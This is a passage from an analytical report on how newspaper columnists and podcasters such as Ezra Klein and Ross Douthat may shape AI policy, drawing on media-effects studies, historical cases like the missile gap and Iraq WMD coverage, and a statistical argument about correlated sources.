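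Trust in the columnist or the newspaper may also matter, but the evidence is limited. *When Do Sources Persuade?* describes an experiment in which researchers presented an invented news outlet to some people as more credible than to others, then asked them to read op-eds attributed to it. The first group trusted the outlet more for up to ten days. There was some evidence that this trust made op-eds on the more partisan subjects more persuasive, but it made no difference on a less politicised one. In 2023, when AI was not yet a very partisan subject, the reputation of the Times may therefore have added little to an argument that readers already found convincing. However, the experiment built trust in a new outlet within a few minutes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of trust developed over ten years of listening to someone's podcast.

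### Facts and opinions

A study of news reports produced a very different result. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. They invited visitors to take part in a study, then showed them a copy of the site with either a true or a false version of one item. In the first of four experiments, some of the 3,251 participants read, correctly, that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others read that it had risen for the fifth year in a row. The researchers told everyone the truth afterwards.

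Of those who saw the true report, 68.5 percent said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one. But the reports had almost no effect on how safe people felt walking alone at night or whether they wanted facial recognition cameras in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap produced much the same pattern.

Some participants saw the item as paid content from TruthExpress.de, a website the researchers had made up. For them, the difference between the true and false versions on crime was 24 points, only about 10 points smaller than when the item appeared to be Focus Online's own reporting. People seem to believe much of what they read even when they have no reason to trust its source.

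These results may differ from those of Coppock and colleagues for two reasons. An op-ed argues for a policy, whereas a news report leaves readers to work out what follows from the facts, and they may not bother. The German experiment was also less likely to find an effect on opinions, because participants saw only a headline and a few sentences, and the policy questions were only loosely connected to the news (someone can believe that crime is falling and still want cameras).

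Columns on AI contain both kinds of material. "AGI will arrive in two or three years" is a factual prediction, and the German experiment suggests that many readers will accept it but that doing so may barely change their views on regulation. Readers of a column that makes the forecast without proposing a policy, an omission Klein complained of to Buchanan, may well believe it and still have no policy to support. By this reasoning, columns that named specific measures, such as Klein's in April 2023 and Roose's in March 2025, had a better chance of changing what readers wanted from the government.

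### Starting a public conversation

A columnist could also influence policymakers by getting enough people to talk about AI that politicians feel they have to respond. Gary King had earlier studied the first step, getting people to talk about an issue, with Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White in a 2017 paper in *Science*.

Researchers spent almost five years persuading mostly small American news outlets to let them decide when certain articles would run. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on the same subject, within a broad area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for the articles to appear in, so they could compare the number of Twitter posts in the two weeks. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

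On average, the outlets published about three additional articles. Posts about the broad policy area rose by 19 percent on the first day. The increase over the week was about 13,000 posts, equal to 63 percent of a normal day's total or 10 percent of a normal week's. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for people with large and small followings.

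If three articles in small outlets can do this, The New York Times can presumably do more. King, Schneer and White looked at a few Times stories published when little else was happening. After one about fracking and drinking water, posts about water quality rose by more than 300 percent for a day. However, they picked that story because it looked likely to have had an effect, and they did not choose its date at random.

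The experiments measured only discussion. King, Schneer and White argue, plausibly, that governments pay attention when many people speak up at once, but they did not test this. They also tried to choose quiet weeks for the experiments. Klein's interview with Toner came out when many others were already discussing the Hugging Face attack, so its own effect on the discussion was probably smaller and would be much harder to detect.

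An older study found that commentators have an even larger effect, this time on opinions. For *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), Benjamin Page, Robert Shapiro and Glenn Dempsey collected 80 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans twice in the same words, and examined the television news broadcast in between. Commentary by television journalists was associated with larger changes in opinion than almost anything else in the news. A single commentary in favour of a policy was associated with a rise of more than four percentage points in support for it. Coppock and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that experts also had a strong effect.

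Four percentage points is 200 times the shift that Coppock and colleagues would expect from a successful op-ed. The much larger audience of a 1970s television network can't fully explain the difference. Much of the influence probably ran from public opinion to the commentators. A commentator who notices that people are turning against a war may say so on air, and the next poll will then show opinion moving in his direction whether or not he persuaded anyone. Commentators and the public may also be reacting to the same events. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey recognised this problem and did not believe that a few broadcasters had moved the country by themselves. They thought the commentaries might reflect what many journalists and other prominent people were already saying.

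The same problem arises with AI. Many politicians became more worried about AI in the eighteen months after Klein interviewed Buchanan, but AI models were also improving rapidly during that time. A study like Page, Shapiro and Dempsey's would make Klein look very influential even if the politicians were reacting to the improvements.

### When politicians follow the news

Studies of the news media's direct effect on politicians have reached conflicting results. Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed 19 of them in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006). Some found that politicians closely follow what the media cover, and others found hardly any effect. Walgrave and Van Aelst concluded that the media's influence depends on the circumstances. It is greater on some issues, especially those that few people experience for themselves. It is also greater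 on symbolic actions, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, than on laws and budgets.

The evidence of columnists' influence in Washington fits these findings fairly well. Few people have direct experience of losing control of a powerful AI, so politicians have to learn about it from others. Klobuchar's quoting of David Brooks at a hearing was a symbolic act, whereas passing a new law takes time and money, and many people with more power than a columnist want a say in it. However, most of the 19 studies counted news coverage of broad issues, so they can't show what a single writer achieved.

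There is also a gap in the research on how columnists influence policymakers. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, describe two groups of agenda-setting scholars who rarely learn from each other. Media scholars typically ask how the news affects what individual members of the public think about, while policy scholars ask what moves the agenda of government as a whole. If a Senate aide hears a podcast and asks for a briefing, the podcast has affected the government's agenda through one individual, so neither group would normally look for the effect.

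One unusual study measured how a news story affected individual policymakers. In 1981 researchers at Northwestern University learned in advance that NBC would broadcast an investigation of fraud in federally funded home health care. They interviewed members of the public, interest group leaders and policymakers before and after the broadcast. They also randomly assigned some members of the public to watch the programme and others to watch something else. Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) report in *Media and Agenda Setting* that both the public and the policymakers came to see the problem as more important. The views of the interest group leaders, who presumably already knew more about it, changed little.

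The Senate did respond. The head of the Better Government Association, a Chicago watchdog group that had worked on the investigation, testified at a Senate hearing on home health care. In October the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report, *Home Health Care Fraud and Abuse* (1981).

Cook and colleagues concluded that the policy response came out of collaboration between the journalists and Senate staff, not from public pressure. Someone who had seen only the broadcast, the polls and the hearing would probably have thought that the programme alarmed the public, who then put pressure on the Senate.

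This is a single case, and fraud is particularly well suited to a Senate subcommittee investigation. The journalists could offer names, documents and witnesses, whereas a columnist with a forecast about AGI has much less that an investigator can use. But the study suggests that a columnist's private contacts, such as Douthat's friendship with Vance, may matter more than the size of his audience.

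### What leaders and their staff read

All of this assumes that policymakers come across the columns. The classic evidence is sociologist Carol Weiss's *What America's Leaders Read* (1974), which drew on interviews with more than 500 people in powerful positions in the early 1970s, including members of Congress, senior civil servants, business executives, union leaders and editors. They read the same few publications, above all The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Many said they got information and ideas from the press even about the fields in which they were supposed to be the experts.

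Weiss's findings help explain why a safety researcher would want to appear in the Times rather than in a newspaper with more readers. A policymaker who reads something there can also assume that colleagues have read it. But the leaders she studied were describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how much serious journalism they read. They also had three television networks and no internet, so people in Washington probably no longer read so many of the same things.

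More recent evidence on congressional staff is harder to use. Much of it comes from publishers and consultants who survey staffers to sell advertising or advice to people who want to reach them. National Journal, for example, has published a series called *Washington in the Information Age* on the news habits of congressional staff, federal officials and lobbyists. These firms have a reason to be accurate, because their clients rely on the results, but also a reason to report that staffers are reachable. There appears to be no public estimate of how many congressional staff listen to Klein or Douthat, and even a good one would measure only exposure.

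Lawmakers routinely circulate op-eds to persuade each other during debates on legislation, according to research that Coppock and colleagues cite. An op-ed is short and in plain English, and a senator can send it round without making the claim personally. A search of the Congressional Record would miss most of these exchanges. A senator who sends out an op-ed has usually already decided how to vote, so the piece can at most persuade the recipients.

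### Why staff need interpreters

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain technology to its members. The office's scientists and engineers wrote long reports for committees on subjects such as acid rain, nuclear weapons and computer security. It had around 140 employees when Congress stopped funding it in 1995, as part of a Republican effort to cut spending on the legislature.

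Other sources of advice also shrank while the federal government became larger and more complicated. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, went from about 5,300 employees in 1979 to about 3,000 in 2015, according to *Vital Statistics on Congress*, a reference work that Washington think tanks maintain. Over the same period, the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from members and their staff, went from nearly 850 employees to just over 600. House committee staff, who draft much of the legislation, shrank by more than a third.

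The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, surveyed senior congressional staff for its report *State of the Congress* (2017). About four in five said it was very important for members to have access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch, but only about a quarter were very satisfied with what they had. Fewer than 200 people answered, and those who did may have been unusually frustrated, but the difference between the two figures is large.

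The figures are somewhat out of date. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team, which does some of what the Office of Technology Assessment used to do. But its reports take time and AI changes quickly, so an aide who has to explain AI agents to a senator the next day might listen to a podcast instead.

This gives staff a reason to turn to a columnist, but it does not show that they do. Lobbyists, think tanks and the AI companies also explain AI for free, and unlike a podcast, they will meet people and answer questions, as Jack Clark did with members of the House China committee. A shortage of independent advice gives all of them more influence, and the companies can afford to send the most people.

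## Earlier columnists who carried warnings to Washington

Coppock and colleagues followed their op-ed readers for thirty days, but historians can trace a warning for years, from the journalist's sources to the government's response, and check whether it was true. Joseph Alsop's columns about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s turned out to be badly wrong, and so did much of what American newspapers reported about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. A long 1963 magazine article about American poverty was broadly right.

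### Joseph Alsop and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The "missile gap" was the claim that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack.

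American officials knew very little about Soviet missile production. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) traced the dispute to "an information gap of major proportions" that lasted until late 1961. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

Alsop's syndicated column often contained secrets. In 1953 he and his brother Stewart, then his co-author, devoted three columns to a classified study of air defence. The columns appeared in more than 150 newspapers, according to Time's *Maginot Line of the Air*. The NSA's *Memorandum for Record* describes how, that August, a CIA official traced an item in another Alsop column to intercepted communications, and the government began asking who could have told Alsop.

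In July 1958 Alsop published a forecast that the Soviet Union would lead the United States in ICBMs by 500 to 30 in 1960 and by 2,000 to 130 in 1963. Phillips (1959) reported in *The Growing Missile Gap* that the figures came from American intelligence estimates.

Declassified papers largely support this. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had once run the Air Force, listed the government's missile plans that August in a top-secret *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*. The United States planned to have 24 ICBMs in 1960, about 65 in 1961 and 120 to 130 in 1962. Alsop's figures for those years were 30, 70 and 130, which are too close to the official ones to be guesses.

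Alsop's Soviet figures are harder to trace. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, had told senators to expect ten Soviet ICBMs in 1958 or 1959 and 500 two or three years later. Alsop expected 500 in 1960, as Air Force intelligence had in late 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. He may have got the number from the Air Force, or from someone who gave him the most alarming reading of the CIA's forecast.

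The Air Force had a stake in high estimates of Soviet missiles. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, points out in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that more Soviet missiles meant a larger budget for American ones. Intelligence analysts had earlier predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers. When the CIA showed that the Soviets were not building them, the forecast became 500 missiles instead.

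Manufacturers also had a stake. Symington went to see Dulles with Thomas Lanphier, a vice president at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, and they told Dulles that his estimates were far too low. When he asked where they got their information, they said it came from his own and other parts of the intelligence system. President Eisenhower privately suspected missile makers of stirring up demand for missiles, and Time offered Lanphier as an example.

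Alsop's forecast also gained credibility through repetition. Phillips, a retired general, reprinted it in the 8 January 1959 issue of *The Reporter*. He noted that Pentagon sources thought it assumed too much Soviet progress, but he believed it. Grogan (1959), an assistant to Dulles, wrote in a memo that Alsop had praised Phillips's article in his column on 7 January. Readers of both men would have seen two well-informed writers agreeing, although Phillips had taken the forecast from Alsop.

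A few weeks after Alsop's forecast, Senator John F. Kennedy warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that the Soviet Union would have several times as many missiles as the United States between 1960 and 1964. He said the Soviet Union might not need to fire them, because it could use them as a shield while it supported small wars and blackmailed American allies.

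The timing and some of the vocabulary suggest that Alsop might have prompted the speech. *Where the Missile Gap Went*, an article in the CIA's files, credits the phrase "missile gap" to a well-known newspaperman, presumably Alsop. But Kennedy credited James Gavin, a general who had recently left the Army and written a book on the subject, and praised Symington's speeches. He did not name Alsop. According to the volunteer-written Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that Symington had passed Air Force estimates to Kennedy. Alsop and Kennedy were also friends. Kennedy could have heard the same claim from so many sources that he might have given much the same speech even if Alsop had never written about missiles.

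The government itself encouraged the belief. In 1959 Eisenhower's defence secretary, Neil McElroy, conceded that the Soviet Union might temporarily lead in ICBMs by 3 to 1, according to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*. Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. Alsop's readers were comparing the most missiles the Soviet Union might build with the number the United States planned to build.

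In July 1960, during Kennedy's campaign for president, Dulles gave him a briefing that covered Soviet missiles. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that this disproves the story that Kennedy knew nothing of the intelligence until he took office. But Dulles could not settle whether there was a missile gap. When Kennedy asked how the American missile programme compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department, and Air Force analysts could still argue that Soviet missiles were hidden in places nobody had photographed. Kennedy raised the gap in at least nine campaign speeches.

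Satellites photographed many of those places over the following year. A memo dated 6 September 1961, published by the Office of the Historian, still described official estimates ranging from "a few" ICBM launchers to 125. Later that month, the intelligence agencies settled on 10 to 25 in the *National Intelligence Estimate* (Office of the Historian, 1961), though Air Force intelligence dissented. The table compares these figures with Alsop's.

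| Year | US: Alsop | US: plans in Symington's letter | USSR: Alsop | USSR: September 1961 estimate | USSR: Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0 | None | 100 | – | – |
| 1960 | 30 | 24 | 500 | – | – |
| 1961 | 70 | About 65 | 1,000 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| 1962 | 130 | 120–130 | 1,500 | – | About 100 |
| 1963 | 130 | – | 2,000 | 75–125 | About 250 |

The 1961 estimates count launchers, each of which could probably fire a second missile some hours after the first. Even allowing for second missiles, Alsop's figure for 1961 was at least 20 times too high. Kaplan and Day put the true number of Soviet ICBMs at four. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. A forecast based on what Soviet factories could produce could not account for that decision.

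The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had also encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that what mattered was whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

According to Weapons and Warfare, Alsop reported the much lower figures at the end of September 1961, so he corrected the record promptly once the officials changed their minds. By then Kennedy was president. On a secret recording, McNamara blames the "myth" of the gap on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy jokes that he was one of those who had spread it. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Alsop helped to make the gap a public issue, but so did the Air Force, the manufacturers, Sputnik and an approaching election.

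### Harrington, Macdonald and the War on Poverty

Michael Harrington, a socialist writer and activist, argued in *The Other America* (1962) that poverty in the United States was more widespread and persistent than most people assumed. He estimated that between 40 and 50 million Americans were poor, about a quarter of the population. His biographer, Maurice Isserman, writes in *Isserman Essay in NY Times Book Review*, published by Hamilton College, that Harrington had first made the case in a magazine article, "Our Fifty Million Poor". Isserman adds that anyone could have used census data to count the households living on less than $3,000 a year, but few people had thought about the result.

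*The Other America* had almost disappeared when Dwight Macdonald reviewed it in The New Yorker. His 13,000-word essay, *Our Invisible Poor* (1963), was the longest book review the magazine had ever run. The book sold 70,000 copies over the next year. The Sidney Hillman Foundation reprinted the essay as a pamphlet and sent up to 100 free copies to anyone who asked.

Macdonald, a critic, read what specialists had published about poverty and explained it in livelier prose. His article was easy to check because it drew on published work. Unlike a columnist, he did not depend on officials for information, write about poverty every week, or build a following among people who cared about social policy.

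In Smithsonian Magazine's *How a New Yorker Article Launched the First Shot in the War*, the historian Jill Lepore writes that Walter Heller, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, gave President Kennedy a copy of the New Yorker article. Kennedy then asked Heller to plan a legislative attack on poverty.

A stronger version of the story credits Macdonald with sparking Kennedy's interest in poverty. In 2008 a writer named Klein, probably Ezra Klein, who was then blogging for The American Prospect, suggested that social policy might have been quite different if Kennedy had missed that issue of The New Yorker. The American Prospect's *Wayback Machine* repeats that Kennedy got the idea for the War on Poverty from the review. A blogger who loved The New Yorker was surprised by the claim and asked in Emdashes' *Did The New Yorker Really Spark the War on Poverty?* (2008) whether it was true.

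Macdonald's review cannot have prompted Kennedy's request to Heller for facts and figures on poverty. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger Jr. recalled in *A Thousand Days* that Kennedy made the request in December 1962, and the review came out the next month. Kennedy had already seen severe poverty while campaigning in West Virginia in 1960, and he had signed laws to help depressed areas in 1961 and to retrain unemployed workers in 1962.

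Harrington's book passes this test, because it had been out since the previous March. Schlesinger thought it had helped strengthen Kennedy's resolve. But it is unclear whether Kennedy read the book, the review or both, and Heller had other evidence. The economist Robert Lampman had studied low incomes for Congress in 1959, and in the spring of 1963 he gave Heller new figures showing that poverty was falling more slowly than before. Kennedy was also proposing a large tax cut that would do little for the poorest Americans, so his advisers also had a political reason to want something for them.

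Historians differ in how much weight they give the article. Keefe (2010) argues that it had an important effect on legislation, though as one of many social and political causes. Carl Brauer's 1982 article on the origins of the programme concentrates on Heller and his colleagues. The two accounts are compatible if Macdonald's main contribution was to give Heller something short and vivid to hand to a president who had already asked about the subject. Senators use op-eds in much the same way to persuade one another. Macdonald's article also made poverty a topic of discussion among educated readers, which probably made a programme easier to propose.

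Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, so nobody can know how far he would have taken the antipoverty work. The day after the assassination, Lyndon Johnson told Heller to continue it. Johnson declared war on poverty in January 1964, and Congress passed the main law that August. Heller's council estimated that about 35 million Americans were poor, which was fewer than Harrington had claimed but still nearly a fifth of the country.

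### Iraq and the exiles

On 26 May 2004, more than a year after the United States invaded Iraq, the editors of The New York Times published a note about its coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. They had reviewed hundreds of articles and found some less rigorous than they should have been. The note was unsigned and ran on page A10. The Austin Chronicle's *Too Little, Late at 'Times'* (2004) argued that this was inadequate for such an important admission.

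Many of the New York Times's faulty articles on Iraq relied on the same group of Iraqi informants, defectors and exiles, according to *NYTimes explains its flawed Iraq reporting* (2004). All of them wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The best known was Ahmad Chalabi, leader of the Iraqi National Congress, who had been an occasional source for the Times since at least 1991 and had introduced its reporters to other exiles. The American government paid his organisation for information during much of this period.

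In December 2001, the Times reporter Judith Miller described a defector's claim that he had worked on secret weapons sites in Iraq. American officials took the man back to Iraq in early 2004 to point out the sites, but found no sign of weapons programmes there.

Reporters tried to confirm such stories with American officials, but the exiles were talking to the officials too, and some officials were eager to believe them. A reporter who heard the same thing from a defector and from the Pentagon might think she had two sources when she had only one. Other newspapers' reports were no better as confirmation. Rose (2004), in *Iraqi defectors tricked us with WMD lies*, admitted that exiles had misled him at The Observer in London. Knight Ridder, an American newspaper chain, reported in March 2004 that Chalabi's organisation had given Congress a list of 108 articles containing its information.

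Officials could also use the press to make their own claims look independent. On 8 September 2002 Miller and Michael Gordon reported in the Times, on the word of administration officials, that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article as evidence on television the same morning. Viewers could easily have thought the newspaper had found this out independently, when the claim came from Cheney's own administration. Government centrifuge experts doubted that the tubes were suitable, but the Times put their doubts deep inside a later article. *How NYT Burned Its Reputation on a Pyre of Lies About Iraq* (Moore, 2004) accused both Chalabi and the White House of manipulating the newspaper.

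The press was therefore carrying the administration's case to the public more than it was warning the administration. Its coverage may have influenced Congress, which authorised the use of force that October. But members had also received an intelligence estimate making similar claims, so the newspapers' own influence is hard to judge.

The editors partly blamed colleagues who were "too intent on rushing scoops into the paper", VOA News reported in *US Newspaper Admits Faults in Iraq War Coverage* (2004). Howell Raines, who had run the newsroom at the time, denied this and blamed the editors who supervised the reporting, according to Getlin's *Former Editor Rejects Thrust of N.Y. Times Note* (2004).

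*The Times and Iraq* (2004), the newspaper's own list of the articles in question, shows that they were news reports. As reporters, Miller and Gordon were responsible for verifying what their sources told them. The note did not deal with columnists, but columnists repeated some of the same claims with fewer qualifications. The list includes an October 2001 report that a leader of the September 11 attacks had met an Iraqi agent in Prague. William Safire, then a Times columnist, soon called the meeting an "undisputed fact", but the commission that investigated the attacks later concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. Thomas Friedman also backed the war, but mainly because he hoped a democratic Iraq would change the region, an argument that depended much less on the exiles.

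### Why the poverty warning held up

All three cases involve sources with something to gain. Harrington was a committed socialist who wanted a much larger welfare state, so to someone who disagreed with him, his motives were no purer than Lanphier's or Chalabi's. His warning was more reliable because people who did not share his politics could check it. Lampman could count poor households from public statistics without having to trust Harrington.

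Alsop's readers could not check his figures on Soviet missiles, and officials who doubted them could not easily correct him because they could not publish photographs from secret spy planes. Secrecy also made the exiles' stories about Iraq hard to check, since a reporter could hardly visit a hidden weapons site. And it gave journalists a reason to trust anyone who offered to show them classified evidence, because few of their competitors had it.

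Independent checks settled both questions, but late. Satellite images disproved the missile gap after the claim had helped Kennedy win an election. In Iraq, the head of the United Nations' nuclear agency told the Security Council on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

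Three cases can't show how often columnists' warnings are right. These are famous partly because two of the warnings were badly wrong and the third preceded a major programme. Historians are less likely to study warnings that nobody acted on or that quietly proved correct. The poverty case also differs from the others in too many ways to isolate one cause. It concerned domestic policy, and Macdonald described existing conditions, while Alsop made a forecast. Secret sources are also sometimes right. In October 1962 Senator Kenneth Keating of New York announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He didn't name his informants, but photographs proved him right within days.

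Claims about AI are harder for outsiders to check than claims about poverty, but easier than claims about missiles. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, and METR was able to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. But when Buchanan told Klein about the trend lines he had seen in the White House, listeners had to take his word for them, and some of the best evidence about future models remains inside companies that have a stake in how people interpret it. A forecast of AGI in two or three years shares another weakness with Alsop's table. Unless the forecaster says whether AGI could arrive by then or probably will, a policymaker may mistake the earliest plausible date for the most likely one.

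## Who the columnists' sources were, and the errors a narrow circle invites

The exiles' stories about Iraq looked better confirmed than they were, because the reporters' sources had been talking to one another. A columnist who writes about AI can also mistake connected sources for independent ones, so it helps to know whom Klein and Douthat have relied on.

### A count of guests

Between January 2023 and October 2026, Klein and Douthat released at least 16 podcast interviews that were mainly about AI. Some guests were not obvious choices. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, explained on The Ezra Klein Show why the administration's treatment of Anthropic had made him furious. Klein also talked to Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, about how to use AI, and to Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, about what AI was doing to the internet.

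In other interviews, AI was one subject among several. In *We Didn't Ask for This Internet* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, the writer Cory Doctorow and the law professor Tim Wu discussed why the internet had got worse, including the spread of AI-generated junk. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also appeared on the show, and Douthat interviewed the investor Peter Thiel.

The table below sorts the guests by the role that best explains why the columnist invited them.

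| Role | AI was the main subject | AI was one subject among several |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab staff | Hassabis, Amodei (twice), Clark | – |
| Safety researchers | Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Toner | – |
| Current or former officials | Nelson, Buchanan, Ball, Bores | Vance |
| Critics of present harms | – | Doctorow, Wu |
| Sceptics of near AGI | Marcus, Narayanan | – |
| Others | Piper, Mollick, Patel | Harari, Thiel |

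Lab staff gave four of the 16 main interviews, and three of those were with founders of Anthropic. Amodei spoke to Klein in 2024 and to Douthat in February 2026, on Interesting Times with Ross Douthat (*Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, 2026). Clark appeared on The Ezra Klein Show twelve days later. Kokotajlo had worked for OpenAI and Toner had sat on its board, so six of the 16 interviews were with current or former staff or board members of frontier labs.

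None of the 16 interviews was with someone known chiefly as a critic of the harm AI does now, such as discrimination. Alondra Nelson comes closest, because she had worked on those harms in the White House, and someone else might reasonably count her as one. Klein interviewed Marcus, a sceptic, in January 2023, and apparently didn't interview another sceptic until Narayanan in October 2026. The Buchanan interview fell in the middle of that gap.

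These numbers are minimums because they come from episode descriptions and published columns, which often don't mention AI when it came up only briefly. They also don't show how much of either columnist's work concerned AI, though it was clearly a small part of Douthat's. A listing for his New York Times Opinion podcast, *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, showed 68 episodes by late May 2026, and AI was the main subject of at least two.

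The columns add only a few names. In 2023 Klein quoted the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, and in 2025 he quoted Clark. Douthat's newsletter about *AI 2027* relied on Kokotajlo.

The most important gap is the people Klein did not name. He said he had come to believe AGI was near because "person after person" had told him so, and he described them only as people who work in labs, researchers who follow the labs' work, and former White House officials. He identified only one of them, Buchanan, in the episode. Nobody outside his production team can say how many there were or how many worked for the same company.

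### Who speaks in AI news

Researchers have studied the sources in news about AI much more than those in opinion columns. In 2018, the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of coverage in six British outlets. A third of the articles were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government sources. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then the institute's director, later reviewed the wider research and similarly concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value.

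In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of the Times's AI articles from January to March 2024. She found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while civil society organisations supplied only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned. The articles called industry insiders "experts" without qualification, but one called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". They also tended to present outsiders as sceptics, whatever the outsiders had said. Barakat works for The Maybe, a public interest firm critical of the industry's influence. Her sample covers only three months, and news about companies will naturally quote their employees.

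By that standard, Klein and Douthat did fairly well, since only a quarter of their main AI interviews were with people then working at a lab. The comparison is rough, though, because an hour-long interview gives a guest far more room than a quotation does.

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland from November 2020 to November 2022. Their coders read 1,588 articles and recorded who had put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. When the researchers used software to identify the speakers instead, politicians came first with 32.8 percent, because the software counted many who were mentioned in an article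 but had said nothing about AI. Automated counts of who speaks in the news may therefore be unreliable.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined whether an article's tone was related to its choice of sources. They studied 208 articles about AI in the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from the year to June 2022. Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company. The researchers also noted whether the people cited had a stake in the product under discussion, as even a university scientist might.

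| People cited | Articles | Mainly positive | Mainly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are very large, but they don't prove that sources determine tone. An article about a new product will quote the people who made it, and an article about a scandal will quote critics, so the subject may explain both the sources and the tone. Reporters could also disagree with their sources. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 percent in the Times and 7 percent in the Journal were still mainly negative. Vicsek and colleagues found that the journalists in these cases had voiced their own criticisms.

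Both studies end before ChatGPT's release, when "AGI" and "superintelligence" hardly ever appeared in the three American papers. More recent work covers tone but not sources. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American coverage of AI stresses caution more than coverage elsewhere, and suggests that this is largely because North American news is more negative about most things. Heavy use of industry sources has evidently not made the coverage cheerful, and in Klein's case the people from the industry were the ones giving the warnings.

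### When ten sources count as two

Klein said his sources had come to him "independent of each other". He probably meant that they hadn't coordinated their calls, and there is no reason to doubt that, but they could still have been relying on the same information.

Some of what Klein said suggests that his sources were not independent of one another. He said they believed AGI was near because of the products they were releasing and what they saw at work. The researchers on his list follow the labs' work, so much of what they knew would have come from the labs. Buchanan recalled the labs telling him that AI was coming sooner than he thought. He also said that people from the labs discuss their techniques at "the right San Francisco house party," though they don't share the models themselves. He was worried about spies, but if engineers from rival companies swap ideas at parties, their forecasts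 aren't independent either.

Many of the sources Klein and Douthat named have also shared employers. Amodei, Clark, Christiano and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI, and Amodei and Clark later helped found Anthropic. Toner and Buchanan had been colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Such overlap is normal in a young field where few people have the relevant skills, and it does not mean they all think alike. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in protest, and Toner voted to remove its chief executive.

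Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap matters. Suppose n people each estimate when AGI will arrive, and each estimate is off by some random error of the same typical size. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, which measures its typical size, the variance of the group's average is:

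σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent sources. The next table gives the result for other correlations.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | What ten sources are worth |
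|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Calling more people from the same circle barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones. Someone from a different circle helps much more. Five sources with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Adding five from the same group raises this only to 1.8, but adding five from a second group, similarly correlated among themselves and uncorrelated with the first, raises it to 3.3. A columnist who has heard from five people in San Francisco should therefore probably call people somewhere else next.

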